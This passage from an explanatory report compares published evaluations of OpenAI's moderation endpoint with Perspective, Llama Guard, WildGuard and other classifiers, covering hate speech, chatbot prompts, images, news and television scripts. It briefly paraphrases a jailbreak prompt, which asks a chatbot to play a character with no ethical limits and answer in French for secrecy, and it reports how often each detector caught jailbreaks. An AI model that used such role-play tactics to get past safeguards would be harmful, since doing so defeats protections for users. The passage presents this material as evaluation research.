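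| TweetHate | 0.844 | 0.865 | 0.825 |

Omni-moderation was slightly ahead of Perspective but no better than the model it replaced. It may even have been slightly worse, because the precision and recall listed for the older model give an F1 score of 0.846, not 0.838. OpenAI's own figures also show no improvement on hate between the two generations.

The scores probably overstate every detector's performance a little, because Becker and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to maximize its F1 score on the same texts they used for the comparison. A developer who has to set the threshold in advance would usually get worse results, especially with omni-moderation or Perspective, whose F1 scores fell quickly on either side of the best threshold. TweetHate's F1 score hardly changed over a wide range of thresholds.

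A threshold that works best overall can also work badly for one subject. With the tuned thresholds, nearly all the detectors wrongly flagged many harmless texts about gay people, including statements of pride. This problem did not appear in the original study's results, and the team concluded that its tuned thresholds must have contributed to it.

The team also generated 10,953 new texts, on which omni-moderation came first on every measure. This is weak evidence of its accuracy, because OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had labelled nearly all the texts. The team suspected that omni-moderation did well because the same company made both models.

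### Does the lead hold for text that people write?

Both HateBench studies included posts by people from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and here they disagree about which service is better:

| F1 on posts by people | OpenAI | Perspective | TweetHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study (text-only model) | 0.632 | 0.679 | 0.742 |
| Replication (omni-moderation) | 0.520 | 0.484 | 0.663 |

The lower scores in the replication don't show that the services got worse, because the two studies appear to calculate scores differently. Shen and colleagues averaged the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts, whereas the replication's figures match the F1 score for hateful texts alone, which is lower when hateful texts are a minority. Comparisons within each study are fairer, and OpenAI and Perspective differ by less than 0.05 in both. TweetHate beat both services by at least 0.06 in the original study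 and by a wider margin in the replication.

OpenAI's model did better in another test on tweets. *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024) compared it with general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 on hateful, offensive and normal tweets, and concluded that it best balanced misses and false alarms. The model correctly passed more than 80% of the normal tweets, but labelled some of the hate speech as harassment.

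In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested omni-moderation, Perspective, Mistral's moderation service and four general-purpose language models on 958,500 hostile sentences. They built the sentences by combining the names of 125 groups with standard insults and calls to action. This made the text less realistic, but it let them test every system on the same insults about the same groups.

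Omni-moderation's scores varied more than those of any other system. The gap between its 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.747, and the maximum score is 1, so at least a quarter of the hostile sentences must have scored 0.253 or less. OpenAI appeared to flag sentences that scored about 0.40 or higher, so these went unflagged.

This doesn't mean that omni-moderation misses a quarter of all hate speech, because OpenAI's policy may not cover some of the test sentences. The groups included college students and members of the Ku Klux Klan, and some of the insults were as mild as calling a group too sensitive. Fasching and Lelkes also tested positive sentences without slurs. Omni-moderation's average score on these was below 0.02, compared with about 0.1 for Perspective, which suggests that omni-moderation would raise few false alarms on simple, friendly sentences.

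## How well does it judge chatbot conversations, compared with later guard models?

In tests on chatbot conversations, the endpoint has usually done much worse than guard models because it misses most of the harmful content. The exception is OpenAI's own test set, where the endpoint's older, text-only models did about as well as guard models or better. Nearly all the published figures come from these older models. They had no categories for fraud, privacy violations or misinformation, which many of the test sets count as harmful, but this explains only part of the gap.

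### What makes conversations different

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *ToxicChat* that people on social media usually state their views directly, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. A request can therefore be harmful without containing a hostile word. One prompt in the training data for the guard model WildGuard asks for a reply implying that all Japanese people are workaholics. Another is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. It asks the chatbot to play a non-human character with no ethical limits and describe the nature of people from the Middle East, in French for secrecy. A harmless question can also sound violent, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

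Replies are a further problem because they can be harmful even when the question is harmless. In an example from *Llama Guard*, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. Other replies, such as "Yes, twice that amount is fine", make no sense without the question, which could be about flour or sleeping pills.

Some rules also apply to only one side of the conversation. Under Llama Guard's rules, if a user talks about harming themselves, any reply that doesn't link to health resources is unsafe, even a kind and supportive one. A classifier given only that reply has no basis for flagging it.

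*Llama Guard* (2023) criticized the available moderation services because none treated prompts and replies as separate tasks. The endpoint still uses the same 13 categories for both. A developer can join a prompt and its reply into a single input, but then the flag doesn't show which one caused it.

More context doesn't always help, though. Lin and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to recognise toxic prompts. It reached an F1 score of 72.1% from the prompts alone and 72.6% when it also saw the chatbot's replies, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They did not test whether seeing the prompt helps a classifier judge the reply, a question that matters more for the endpoint.

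### A test on real prompts

ToxicChat contains 10,166 first messages that people sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna in March and April 2023. The team treated 4,668 messages with very low Perspective scores as harmless, and four researchers labelled the rest. In a trial, this shortcut missed 1 of 48 toxic messages. About 7.1% of the final dataset is toxic.

Lin and colleagues used OpenAI's own flag and, for Perspective, the threshold of 0.7 that its website recommended. They tested on the messages that people had labelled:

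| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | 84.3% | 11.7% | 20.6% | 10.5% |
| Perspective | 90.9% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 83.5% |

At these rates, if 71 of 1,000 messages were toxic, the endpoint would flag about 10 messages, 8 of them correctly, and miss the other 63 toxic ones. A flag would therefore be good evidence that a message was toxic. But about 6% of the unflagged messages would also be toxic, compared with 7% of all messages, so a developer could infer very little from the absence of a flag.

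About a quarter of the toxic messages are jailbreaks, which OpenAI has no category for. Leaving them out would raise the endpoint's recall only to about 12%, because it caught nearly the same share of jailbreaks as of toxic messages in general.

The difference between comments and prompts seems to matter more. The same RoBERTa model had an F1 score of only 28.4% when trained on Jigsaw's online comments instead of ToxicChat. Training on ToxicChat gave it an advantage, because the training and test messages came from the same website and were labeled by the same annotators. Even so, the drop suggests that a detector can learn a lot about abusive comments and still miss harmful prompts.

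### Best on its own test, worst on the others

The widest comparison is in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024). Their team, led from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, built the guard model WildGuard and compared it with the endpoint on nine public test sets and their own, WildGuardTest. They used the labels the endpoint returned instead of setting their own threshold. In the table below, Llama Guard is the first version of Meta's guard model.

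| F1 score, in percent | Endpoint | Llama Guard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | | |
| OpenAI's 2022 test set | 79.0 | 75.8 | 72.1 |
| ToxicChat | 25.4 | 61.6 | 70.8 |
| Aegis | 31.9 | 74.1 | 89.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 63.0 | 93.0 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 9.6 | 67.2 | 98.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 12.1 | 56.0 | 88.9 |
| **Replies** | | | |
| HarmBench | 20.6 | 52.0 | 86.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 10.1 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
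| BeaverTails | 15.7 | 67.1 | 84.4 |
| XSTest | 46.6 | 82.0 | 94.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 16.9 | 50.5 | 75.4 |

The endpoint scored higher than every other system in the study on OpenAI's set and lower than every other system on all the rest.

The prompts in SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench are all harmful, so every flag is correct. Precision is therefore 100%, and recall = F1 / (2 − F1). By this formula, the endpoint caught about 46% of the SimpleSafetyTests prompts but only 5% of the HarmBench ones.

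The F1 score on ToxicChat is nearly five points higher than the one Lin and colleagues reported. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies, and the test data may also differ. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, treats scores as not comparable if they come from different releases of ToxicChat, use different thresholds, or match labels differently. Both studies still found the same basic problem.

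Rao and colleagues also tested how well the endpoint recognises refusals, and it scored 71.4% on replies to harmful prompts. This figure is misleading because the team presumably treated any reply the endpoint called safe as a refusal, as they did with the guard models. Under that rule, a detector that rarely flags anything will correctly label nearly every refusal, but it will also mislabel as refusals many replies that did what the user asked.

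### Harms it had no category for

OpenAI labelled its test set by its own taxonomy, while the makers of the other sets used theirs. As with hate speech, the endpoint did best on data that followed OpenAI's definitions. The definitions differ much more for conversations, because tests for guard models include whole subjects that the text-only endpoint was never meant to cover.

*Llama Guard* reports results by category, so these subjects can be separated from the rest. Meta's specialists labelled 13,997 prompts and their replies, and set a quarter of them aside for testing. The table gives the AUPRC for prompts. The "random" column gives an estimated score for guessing, based on how common each kind of harm was in the full dataset.

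| Harm in Meta's taxonomy | Endpoint had a category? | Random | Endpoint | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | Yes | 0.195 | 0.666 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content | Yes | 0.038 | 0.231 | 0.692 |
| Self-harm | Yes | 0.012 | 0.417 | 0.842 |
| Criminal planning | Partly | 0.351 | 0.596 | 0.927 |
| Drugs and other controlled substances | No | 0.073 | 0.085 | 0.944 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | No | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.798 |

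The endpoint was barely better than guessing on drugs and weapons. On replies about drugs, it scored 0.067, slightly below the 0.081 that guessing would give. These results are weak evidence about the model's quality, because OpenAI had not built it to detect such content.

In the categories it had, the endpoint did much better than guessing but was still far behind Llama Guard. Missing categories can't explain that gap, but different rules within a category may explain some of it, since Meta's sexual category covers statements that encourage sex acts and OpenAI's covers content meant to arouse. Llama Guard was also trained on the other three quarters of the same data, labelled by the same people. The self-harm result is also uncertain because the test quarter probably contained only about 22 self-harm prompts.

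Meta's method probably favoured the endpoint, if anything. When Meta tested the endpoint on one kind of harm, it left out prompts that contained other kinds. For example, the endpoint only had to distinguish weapons prompts from safe ones, while Llama Guard had to distinguish them from all other prompts, including harmful ones.

WildGuardTest has an even broader taxonomy. It contains 754 harmful prompts and 945 harmless ones. Sorting its harm categories by whether OpenAI's taxonomy roughly covers them gives this picture:

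| Harmful prompts in WildGuardTest | Number | Share | OpenAI category? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence, hate, stereotypes, sexual content | 204 | 27% | Yes |
| Cyberattacks, fraud, other illegal activity | 108 | 14% | Since September 2024 |
| Mental health crises and over-reliance on AI | 47 | 6% | Partly |
| Privacy and copyright | 162 | 21% | No |
| Misinformation | 89 | 12% | No |
| Unethical acts and other harms | 144 | 19% | Mostly no |

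A detector that flagged every prompt in the first row and nothing else would have a recall of 27% and an F1 score of about 43%. The endpoint's F1 score was 12.1%. Unless many of its flags were wrong, it caught only about 6% or 7% of the harmful prompts, and at most about a quarter of those in the first row.

The missing categories limited the endpoint to a low maximum score, and it still scored well below that maximum. Part of the remaining gap probably exists because a request for hateful text differs from hateful text itself. The prompt about Japanese workers asks for a stereotype but contains no abuse, and OpenAI's rules may allow it even though the endpoint covers the subject.

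On WildGuardTest, the endpoint's F1 score fell from 16.3% on direct requests to 6.8% on requests disguised with jailbreak tactics. Because the score was very low even on direct requests, jailbreaks don't explain most of the failure.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that other models may do worse on their test, WildGuardTest, because of different definitions of harm, so developers should read the results in light of what they want to block. The test shows that the endpoint won't work for a company that wants to block requests for private addresses, but the overall score is much less useful to a company that only wants to block threats and sexual content.

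### A strict flag on a better ranking

The result also depends on the measure used, as a study from the chip company NVIDIA shows. In *AEGIS* (2024), Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues collected prompts from Anthropic's public data on harmful conversations, generated replies with a model from the French company Mistral, and had 12 annotators label them. The test set has 1,199 items: 639 unsafe, 412 safe and 148 ambiguous.

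The endpoint's AUPRC on this set was 0.895, not far below the original Llama Guard's 0.930 or the 0.941 of NVIDIA's versions of it. But its F1 score was 0.34, compared with 0.62 for Llama Guard and up to 0.89 for NVIDIA's models. The endpoint usually scored unsafe conversations higher than safe ones, but most unsafe conversations still fell below the flagging threshold. If most of its flags were correct, an F1 score of 0.34 implies that it caught about 21% of the unsafe conversations.

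Both figures should be compared with guessing. More than half of the test set is unsafe, so random scores would give an AUPRC of at least 0.53. A program that flagged every item would get an F1 score of about 0.70, twice the endpoint's. F1 heavily penalises a detector that flags few items when so much of the test set is harmful. A program that flagged everything would be useless on a real service, where most conversations are harmless.

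The same pattern appears on ToxicChat. *Llama Guard* reports an AUPRC of 0.588 for the endpoint and 0.626 for Meta's model. Ghosh and colleagues repeated the test and got 0.664 for Llama Guard. The gap is modest in both cases. But when Rao and colleagues compared the two models' flags on ToxicChat, the endpoint's F1 score was 25.4% and Llama Guard's was 61.6%.

| Endpoint compared with Llama Guard on ToxicChat | Endpoint | Llama Guard |
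|---|---|---|
| AUPRC (no threshold) | 0.588 | 0.626 to 0.664 |
| F1 (each model's own verdict) | 25.4% | 61.6% |

The tests took place months apart, so OpenAI may have updated the endpoint between them. Still, much of Llama Guard's lead on real user prompts seems to come from flagging more readily. A developer could have closed some of that gap by setting a lower threshold for the endpoint, but this would have caused more false alarms. In Lin and colleagues' trial, higher scores generally meant a higher chance of toxicity, but no threshold cleanly separated toxic messages from harmless ones. No threshold would have helped with weapons and drugs, because the text-only endpoint scored harmful prompts on these subjects hardly any higher than safe ones.

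Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA concluded that the existing services had trouble with unfamiliar kinds of data, which limits their practical use. Their figures don't fully support this, because the endpoint's high AUPRC shows that it handled the unfamiliar data fairly well. Its low F1 score comes mostly from the threshold OpenAI set for flagging content. Developers who rely on the flag therefore have the problem the paper describes, but those who use the scores may not.

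### Who ran the tests?

Meta, NVIDIA and Ai2 were each presenting their own guard model, and each model did best, or close to it, on its maker's own test set. This can happen without any dishonesty, because each team chose which harms to count and trained its model on data labelled in the same way as the test. The endpoint wasn't trained to match those tests, and none of the teams had a reason to look for the threshold that suited it best.

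The papers also share more evidence than they seem to. Meta and NVIDIA both drew their prompts from Anthropic's data. NVIDIA copied the endpoint's results on ToxicChat and on OpenAI's set from Meta's paper, so the 0.588 that appears in both is a single measurement. Ai2 used the endpoint to supply the harm labels for 1,888 real user prompts in the training data for WildGuard, which then beat the endpoint. WildGuard's F1 score on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points when the team left those prompts out, so the endpoint's labels were apparently good enough to help train it.

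There are good reasons to believe the main finding anyway. Ai2 gained nothing by making Meta's and NVIDIA's models look good, but those models also beat the endpoint in its tests on every set except OpenAI's. Meta and Ai2 both found that the endpoint beat Llama Guard on that set. Ai2 and NVIDIA also measured similar F1 scores for the endpoint on NVIDIA's test set, 31.9% and 34% respectively.

Lin and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, also found that the endpoint missed most toxic prompts, with a recall of 11.7%. They had no commercial detector or guard model to promote, but they had some interest in showing that existing tools fail, because this made their new dataset more valuable. Their study came out before Llama Guard, so it can't confirm that guard models do better.

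OpenAI's 2025 report on gpt-oss-safeguard leaves out the endpoint but gives F1 scores on ToxicChat of 76% to 81% for six of the company's newer models, including the general-purpose GPT-5. On OpenAI's 2022 set, the same models scored barely higher than the 79.0% that Ai2 had measured for the text-only endpoint. The endpoint was thus about 50 points behind models released years later on real chatbot prompts, but close to them on a test that followed OpenAI's taxonomy. This comparison is approximate, because the two teams may have used different releases of ToxicChat and OpenAI wrote a special prompt for its models. OpenAI also has an interest in the results.

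### What is known about the current model

Omni-moderation should do better on some of these tests, because its two "illicit" categories cover advice on crimes and weapons. The old results for drugs and weapons are therefore weak evidence about the model that OpenAI serves now. But even with the new categories, OpenAI's taxonomy clearly covers only about 41% of the harmful prompts in WildGuardTest. A model that flagged all of these and nothing else would have an F1 score of about 59%, well below the 88.9% that Rao and colleagues reported for WildGuard.

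*Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark, tested both generations on a subject far from OpenAI's taxonomy. Some of its requests are based on the European Union's AI Act and sorted into 27 categories of risk. For example, the Act bans social scoring, where authorities or companies rate people by their behaviour, and none of the endpoint's categories covers this.

| Average F1 on requests based on the EU AI Act | |
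|---|---|
| OpenAI, text-only model | 0.000 |
| OpenAI, omni-moderation | 0.113 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.130 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.283 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.478 |
| Llama Guard 3 (smallest version) | 0.504 |

Omni-moderation improved on its predecessor, which correctly flagged almost nothing, but it still scored below the other systems in the table. However, the highest score may not reflect skill. The smallest Llama Guard 3 scored between 0.466 and 0.545 in all 27 categories, which looks a lot like guessing, since flipping a coin would give an F1 score of 0.5 if half of the requests were harmful. Omni-moderation's low score mainly reflects how seldom it flagged these requests, as one would expect from OpenAI's taxonomy.

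The benchmark as a whole covers eight fields, including finance, law and computer code. Its conference abstract, which spells the name *PolyGuard*, reports that many of the 19 guardrail systems tested did well on some risks and badly on others. So guard models also have gaps in coverage, though not always the same ones as the endpoint. Poly-Guard introduces a dataset rather than a guard model, and it too reports that omni-moderation trailed its competitors on this subject.

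Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested omni-moderation more broadly in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, using 7,232 prompts from WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. Of XSTest's 450 prompts, 250 are safe questions with alarming words, so a detector that simply flags more prompts scores worse on it. The charts show how much harmful content each system caught and how much safe content it let through, which is more informative than F1 alone.

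The comparison is only partly independent, because Artificial Analysis produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose guard models are among those tested, although Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. The headline score gives WildGuardTest the same weight as the other two sets, which puts omni-moderation at a disadvantage because WildGuardTest covers subjects that OpenAI's taxonomy leaves out. The speed comparison isn't quite even either, because the team timed the guard models on its own powerful hardware but had to reach omni-moderation over the internet. The test also used only prompts, so it doesn't measure how well omni-moderation judges a chatbot's replies.

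Developers may not find a simple published score for the endpoint. Mozilla.ai's software for using different guardrails through one interface includes it, but the *OpenAI Moderation* page lists no benchmark results. By default, the software also rejects any text with a category score above 0.5, even if OpenAI did not flag it, so two developers who both use OpenAI's moderation may block different messages.

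## Which kinds of harm does it miss, and where does it see harm that is not there?

The endpoint's text-only models missed nearly all unsafe advice about weapons, drugs and fraud, but did much better on suicide and child abuse. Their false alarms mostly involved crime stories, superhero scripts and arguments about politics or religion. Omni-moderation, the current model, labels a large share of ordinary news as violence. Many of these misses and false alarms follow from how OpenAI defines its categories.

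### Requests for dangerous help

*SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023) contains 100 short English prompts that almost any chatbot should refuse, 20 for each of five kinds of harm. Half are questions, such as whether to start a Ponzi scheme, and half are commands, such as a demand for bomb-making instructions. The team gave the prompts to 15 language models, with and without an added instruction to be careful. Three trained annotators judged the 3,000 replies and found 608 unsafe.

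The team ran the endpoint at the end of January 2024, when it still used a text-only model with 11 categories. The endpoint flagged 43 of the 100 prompts, compared with 34 for Perspective and 66 for Llama Guard. Later results from Rao and colleagues imply a similar rate of about 46% on the same prompts. GPT-4, when asked whether each prompt was safe, judged all 100 unsafe. The set has no harmless prompts, so it can't measure over-flagging.

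The replies were a better test because most of them were safe:

| System | Unsafe replies caught | Safe replies wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's endpoint | 29% | 19% |
| Perspective | 18% | 14% |
| Mistral's moderation prompt | 75% | 62% |
| GPT-4 with a short prompt | 95% | 12% |

The endpoint classified 70% of the replies correctly, while labeling every reply safe would have been correct 80% of the time. About 72% of the roughly 630 replies it flagged were safe.

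The results by kind of harm are more informative:

| Kind of harm | Closest category in January 2024 | Unsafe replies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal items, such as drugs and guns | None | 0% |
| Scams and fraud | None | 4% |
| Physical harm | Violence | 0% |
| Child abuse | Sexual/minors | About 73%, combined with the row below |
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | Self-harm | About 73%, combined with the row above |

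The 73% is an estimate. Based on the paper's percentages, about 234 of the unsafe replies concerned child abuse or suicide. The endpoint correctly flagged about 176 unsafe replies in all, and about 6 of those came from the other three areas. That leaves about 170 of the 234 replies on child abuse or suicide.

These results don't show that the endpoint could tell a dangerous reply about suicide from a helpful one, because Vidgen and colleagues sent each reply together with its prompt. The prompt alone may have triggered many of the flags. It probably also explains some of the false alarms on safe replies, since a request for child abuse material followed by a refusal still contains the request.

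The lack of a suitable category may also explain why the endpoint caught none of the unsafe replies about physical harm. Vidgen and colleagues argue that missing categories can't explain every failure, because the endpoint had a violence category. But that category covers depictions of death, violence or injury, and instructions for making a bomb may not depict anyone being hurt. Omni-moderation has a more suitable category, illicit/violent, although it had one of the lowest scores in OpenAI's own tests.

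Fraud advice should now fall under the broader illicit category, but misinformation and violations of privacy still have no category.

The threshold also affected how many unsafe replies the endpoint missed. When Vidgen and colleagues replaced OpenAI's flags with a cut-off of 0.5 for every category, the endpoint caught 39% of unsafe replies, up from 29%, while false alarms rose from 19% to 23%.

### What omni-moderation misses in images and text

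Besides hateful tweets, *Advancing Content Moderation* covered images and adult text:

| Test material | Harmful items | Omni-moderation caught | GPT-4o caught | Omni-moderation's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of naked people | 400 | 67.0% | 92.0% | 0 of 400 |
| Pornographic cartoons | 400 | 93.0% | 97.0% | 0 of 500 |
| Pornographic sketches | 500 | 67.4% | 91.8% | 0 of 500 |
| Graphic violence in images | 350 | 75.4% | 92.9% | No harmless images in the test |
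| Adult article descriptions (text) | 338 | 79.9% | 93.5% | 0 of 512 |

Omni-moderation raised no false alarms on 1,912 harmless items, which would be unlikely if its true false-alarm rate on similar material were above about 0.2%. A lower threshold might therefore have caught more of the sexual content with few false alarms, at least where the harmless material is as easy to recognise as it was here.

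Some of the missed photos may not break OpenAI's rules. The sexual category covers content meant to arouse, and the photos show people naked in places such as forests, beaches and supermarkets, which isn't necessarily sexual. Omni-moderation also missed a third of the sketches, and this explanation doesn't apply to them because the makers of that dataset had labelled them pornographic.

The researchers also helped GPT-4o by giving it a short list of possible answers for each test, such as "violence", "graphic violence" and "normal", while omni-moderation had to use its standard categories. The graphic violence test had no harmless images, so a model could have scored 100% by always choosing one of the two violent labels.

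The gap was much wider on a set of 423 images of drug, alcohol and child abuse. Omni-moderation recognised 29% of the drug images, 4% of the alcohol images and 17% of the child abuse images, while GPT-4o recognised 92%, 95% and 82%. The drug and alcohol results are weak evidence of omni-moderation's quality, since its illicit categories work only on text and alcohol has no category of its own. The child abuse result is harder to judge because the category for sexual content involving minors also works only on text, but the violence category accepts images and should cover a picture of an adult beating a child.

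The researchers didn't test omni-moderation on videos, because it couldn't take several frames as one input.

They also tested omni-moderation on 39,650 tweets about gender-based violence. It labelled 89% of the tweets about sexual violence as violent. It labelled 23% of those about physical violence as normal, close to GPT-4o's 25%. It missed 32% of those about harmful traditional practices, but there were fewer than 200 such tweets. It also missed many tweets about emotional and economic violence. OpenAI's definition of violence doesn't clearly cover these, because controlling a partner's money, for example, causes no physical injury.

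This test counts every flag on a tweet about violence as a success, even if the writer was reporting or condemning an assault. Studies of fiction may count similar flags as errors.

### News about violence

*Advancing Content Moderation* also ran omni-moderation on about 223,000 news articles published between 2013 and 2023 in the general US sections of five outlets. Those sections include crime reporting.

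| Outlet | Articles | Labelled as violence |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 16,750 | 48.9% |
| The Daily Beast | 14,400 | 47.8% |
| CNN | 30,600 | 38.2% |
| The Washington Times | 103,550 | 25.3% |
| Newsweek | 57,650 | 20.5% |

Overall, omni-moderation flagged about 29% of the articles (roughly 65,000) for violence. Nobody had labelled the articles by hand, so this is not an error rate, and many probably do describe violence. But a website that automatically hid everything flagged for violence would lose nearly three in ten of these articles.

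GPT-4o was less sensitive, labelling 25% of the Fox News articles and 22% of the Daily Beast articles as violence. All the models flagged little in a further test on about 700,000 Amazon reviews of beauty products, so omni-moderation doesn't flag ordinary writing indiscriminately. Its flags on news seem to depend on the subject.

### Would it allow popular television?

Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, asked whether people could use ChatGPT to write the kind of television that many Americans watch. They collected synopses of 1,392 episodes from the first seasons of 100 popular shows. After replacing most of the characters' names, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from the synopses. They then sent these scripts and 81 real ones to the endpoint, which was using text-moderation-006.

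| Scripts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real scripts | 81 | 69.1% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 6,618 | 18.6% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 3,309 | 17.2% |

For 96 of the 100 shows, the endpoint flagged a GPT-3.5 script for at least one episode. It flagged half of the real scripts for episodes rated TV-PG and 71% of those for episodes rated TV-14. OpenAI required its users to be at least 13, so according to the ratings, much of this material was suitable for nearly all of them.

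The gap between real and generated scripts doesn't show that the endpoint treats human writing more harshly. A real script averaged about 11,700 words, while in a trial the chosen prompt produced scripts of about 580 words, which leaves much less room for a fight or a murder. The language models also seem to have toned down the stories. Sexual content scored much lower in their scripts than in the real ones, and GPT-4 sometimes refused to write the script.

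The endpoint also sometimes gave different scores for the same text, so the team submitted each generated script 20 times and each real one 60 times. In their trials, they counted a script as flagged if even one run produced a flag. If they did the same in the main test, a borderline real script had three times as many chances as a generated one to be flagged.

Violence was by far the most common reason for high scores. The five shows with the largest share of flagged GPT-3.5 scripts were *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, all known for fights or other violent scenes. To separate the effects of genre, the team used a linear regression, which estimates how much each genre changes an episode's chance of a flag when its age rating and other genres stay the same:

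| Genre | Change in the chance of a flag, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Drama | +26 |
| Animation | +25 |
| Science fiction | +23 |
| Horror | +22 |
| Crime | +17 |
| Fantasy | +12 |
| Thriller | +9 |
| Mystery | −8 |

These are the statistically significant results. An episode can belong to several genres, so a crime drama gets both increases, which total about 43 points. A higher age rating added about 4 points. Animation stands out because its scripts scored high for harassment, which makes sense for a group that includes *South Park* and *Rick and Morty*. Romance made almost no difference.

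The flag rates alone don't prove Mahomed and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT would block much of mainstream television. In late 2023, the team saw ChatGPT either hide problematic text or leave it visible with an orange warning. The endpoint's yes-or-no flag doesn't show which would have happened.

The team also estimated the score at which each category triggers a flag. It was about 0.62 for violence, 0.53 for sexual content, 0.42 for harassment and only 0.01 for self-harm instructions. The high threshold for violence may explain why a flat cut-off of 0.5 caught more unsafe replies in SimpleSafetyTests than the endpoint's own thresholds did. Even with that high threshold, the endpoint flagged many television scripts for violence.

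### Which groups do the false alarms affect?

The television study had too few episodes about particular social groups to compare the groups reliably. Several of the same researchers took part in a larger audit, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025), which covered five services: OpenAI's endpoint, Perspective, Google's moderation service, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. OpenAI's endpoint had 11 categories, so it was still using a text-only model. Its thresholds differed from those in the television study, which suggests that OpenAI had updated the model between the two studies.

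Proebsting and colleagues used seven datasets. Four contain short online posts, comments or template sentences, about 544,000 texts in total. The other three are OpenAI's 2022 test set, a set of film plots and a set of television synopses, with about 24,000 texts in total. They treated a film plot as harmless if the film was rated PG-13 or lower, and a television synopsis as harmless if the episode was rated TV-14 or lower. They sorted the texts by whether each concerned any of nine groups, such as women, white people or people with disabilities.

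Their measure, the speech suppression ratio, considers only harmless texts:

speech suppression = false positive rate for texts about the group / false positive rate for all texts.

Suppose a service wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 harmless texts, a rate of 5%. If 100 of the 1,000 texts are about Muslims and the service flags 10 of them, the rate for that group is 10%. The ratio of the group's rate to the overall rate is then 2. A ratio of 1 means that the two rates are equal.

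This table shows the results for OpenAI's flags. The last column shows how much a mention of the group multiplied the odds of a false alarm. These figures come from a single regression on all the harmless texts, which controlled for text length, dataset type, slurs and mentions of other groups.

| Group | Ratio, online comments | Ratio, plots and OpenAI's test set | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
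| Non-Christian religions | 2.19 | 4.35 | 3.1 |
| Women | 1.65 | 2.95 | 2.0 |
| LGBT people | 1.35 | 1.64 | 1.7 |
| Men | 1.59 | 5.05 | 1.6 |
| White people | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.6 |
| Non-white people | 1.35 | 2.95 | 1.4 |
| Christians | 1.23 | 1.51 | 1.3 |
| Straight people | 1.01 | 1.98 | 1.0 |
| People with disabilities | 0.72 | 2.88 | 0.9 |

The endpoint's most consistent problem is with texts about non-Christian religions. Among the online comments, it flagged 12,880 of 29,117 harmless texts about these religions (44%), compared with about 20% of all harmless comments. This topic also has the largest effect in the regression.

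The figure of 5.05 for men is much less reliable, because it combines sources with very different false positive rates. The paper's counts imply rates of about 14% on OpenAI's test set, 7% on film plots and 0.3% on short television synopses. About nine in ten of the texts about men came from the first two. Even if the endpoint had treated men like everyone else within each source, their ratio would have been between 2 and 4. Men are close to the middle in the regression.

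The method for finding texts about men may also have affected the result. In OpenAI's test set and some of the comment datasets, the team searched for words linked to each group. The list for men includes several vulgar words, so a sexual text could count as being about men because it contains one of them.

The ratio can also make a worse service look better. On the plots and OpenAI's test set, Claude's ratio for men was 2.96, compared with 5.05 for OpenAI. Yet Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of the harmless texts about men, while OpenAI flagged 16%. Claude's ratio was lower because its overall false alarm rate was higher, at 8% compared with OpenAI's 3%.

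Perspective had the most even results across groups. It returns only scores, so the team compared the median score for harmless texts about each group with the median for all harmless texts. Perspective's highest ratio on this score-based measure was 1.58, for comments about LGBT people, while OpenAI's was 3.26, for comments about non-Christian religions.

### The reasons for the false alarms

Proebsting and colleagues found that the type of false alarm often matched a stereotype about the group each text was about. Texts about disability were more likely than others to be flagged for self-harm, and texts about non-Christian religions were more likely to be flagged for hate. Texts about LGBT people were more likely to be flagged as sexual, but so were texts about straight people.

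Some of these links may have simpler explanations. The team's disability group includes mental health search terms such as "depression" and "anxiety", and people often discuss self-harm in that context. Many of the films in the straight group are romantic comedies, which are more likely than most films to mention sex.

One of the comment datasets removes most of this context by putting different groups into the same short phrases, such as "hug gay" and "hug male". On these phrases, OpenAI's ratio was 3.59 for LGBT people, 1.83 for straight people and close to zero for every other group. Words for sexual orientation can therefore cause false alarms on their own, though the endpoint flagged only 79 of 7,400 harmless phrases about LGBT people, or about 1%. OpenAI had trained its original model on similar templates, which may be why it did so well on most groups here. The rates were far higher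 on real comments, so good results on these phrases are weak evidence of how the endpoint handles ordinary writing.

The team also read 50 of OpenAI's false alarms from the online comments and 50 from the plots and test set. A text could have more than one theme:

| Theme | Online comments | Plots and OpenAI's test set |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 42 | 10 |
| Bias against a group | 23 | 7 |
| Religion | 17 | 7 |
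| Violence | 8 | 29 |
| Sexual content | 3 | 25 |
| Targeted hate | 3 | 1 |
| None of these | 2 | 1 |

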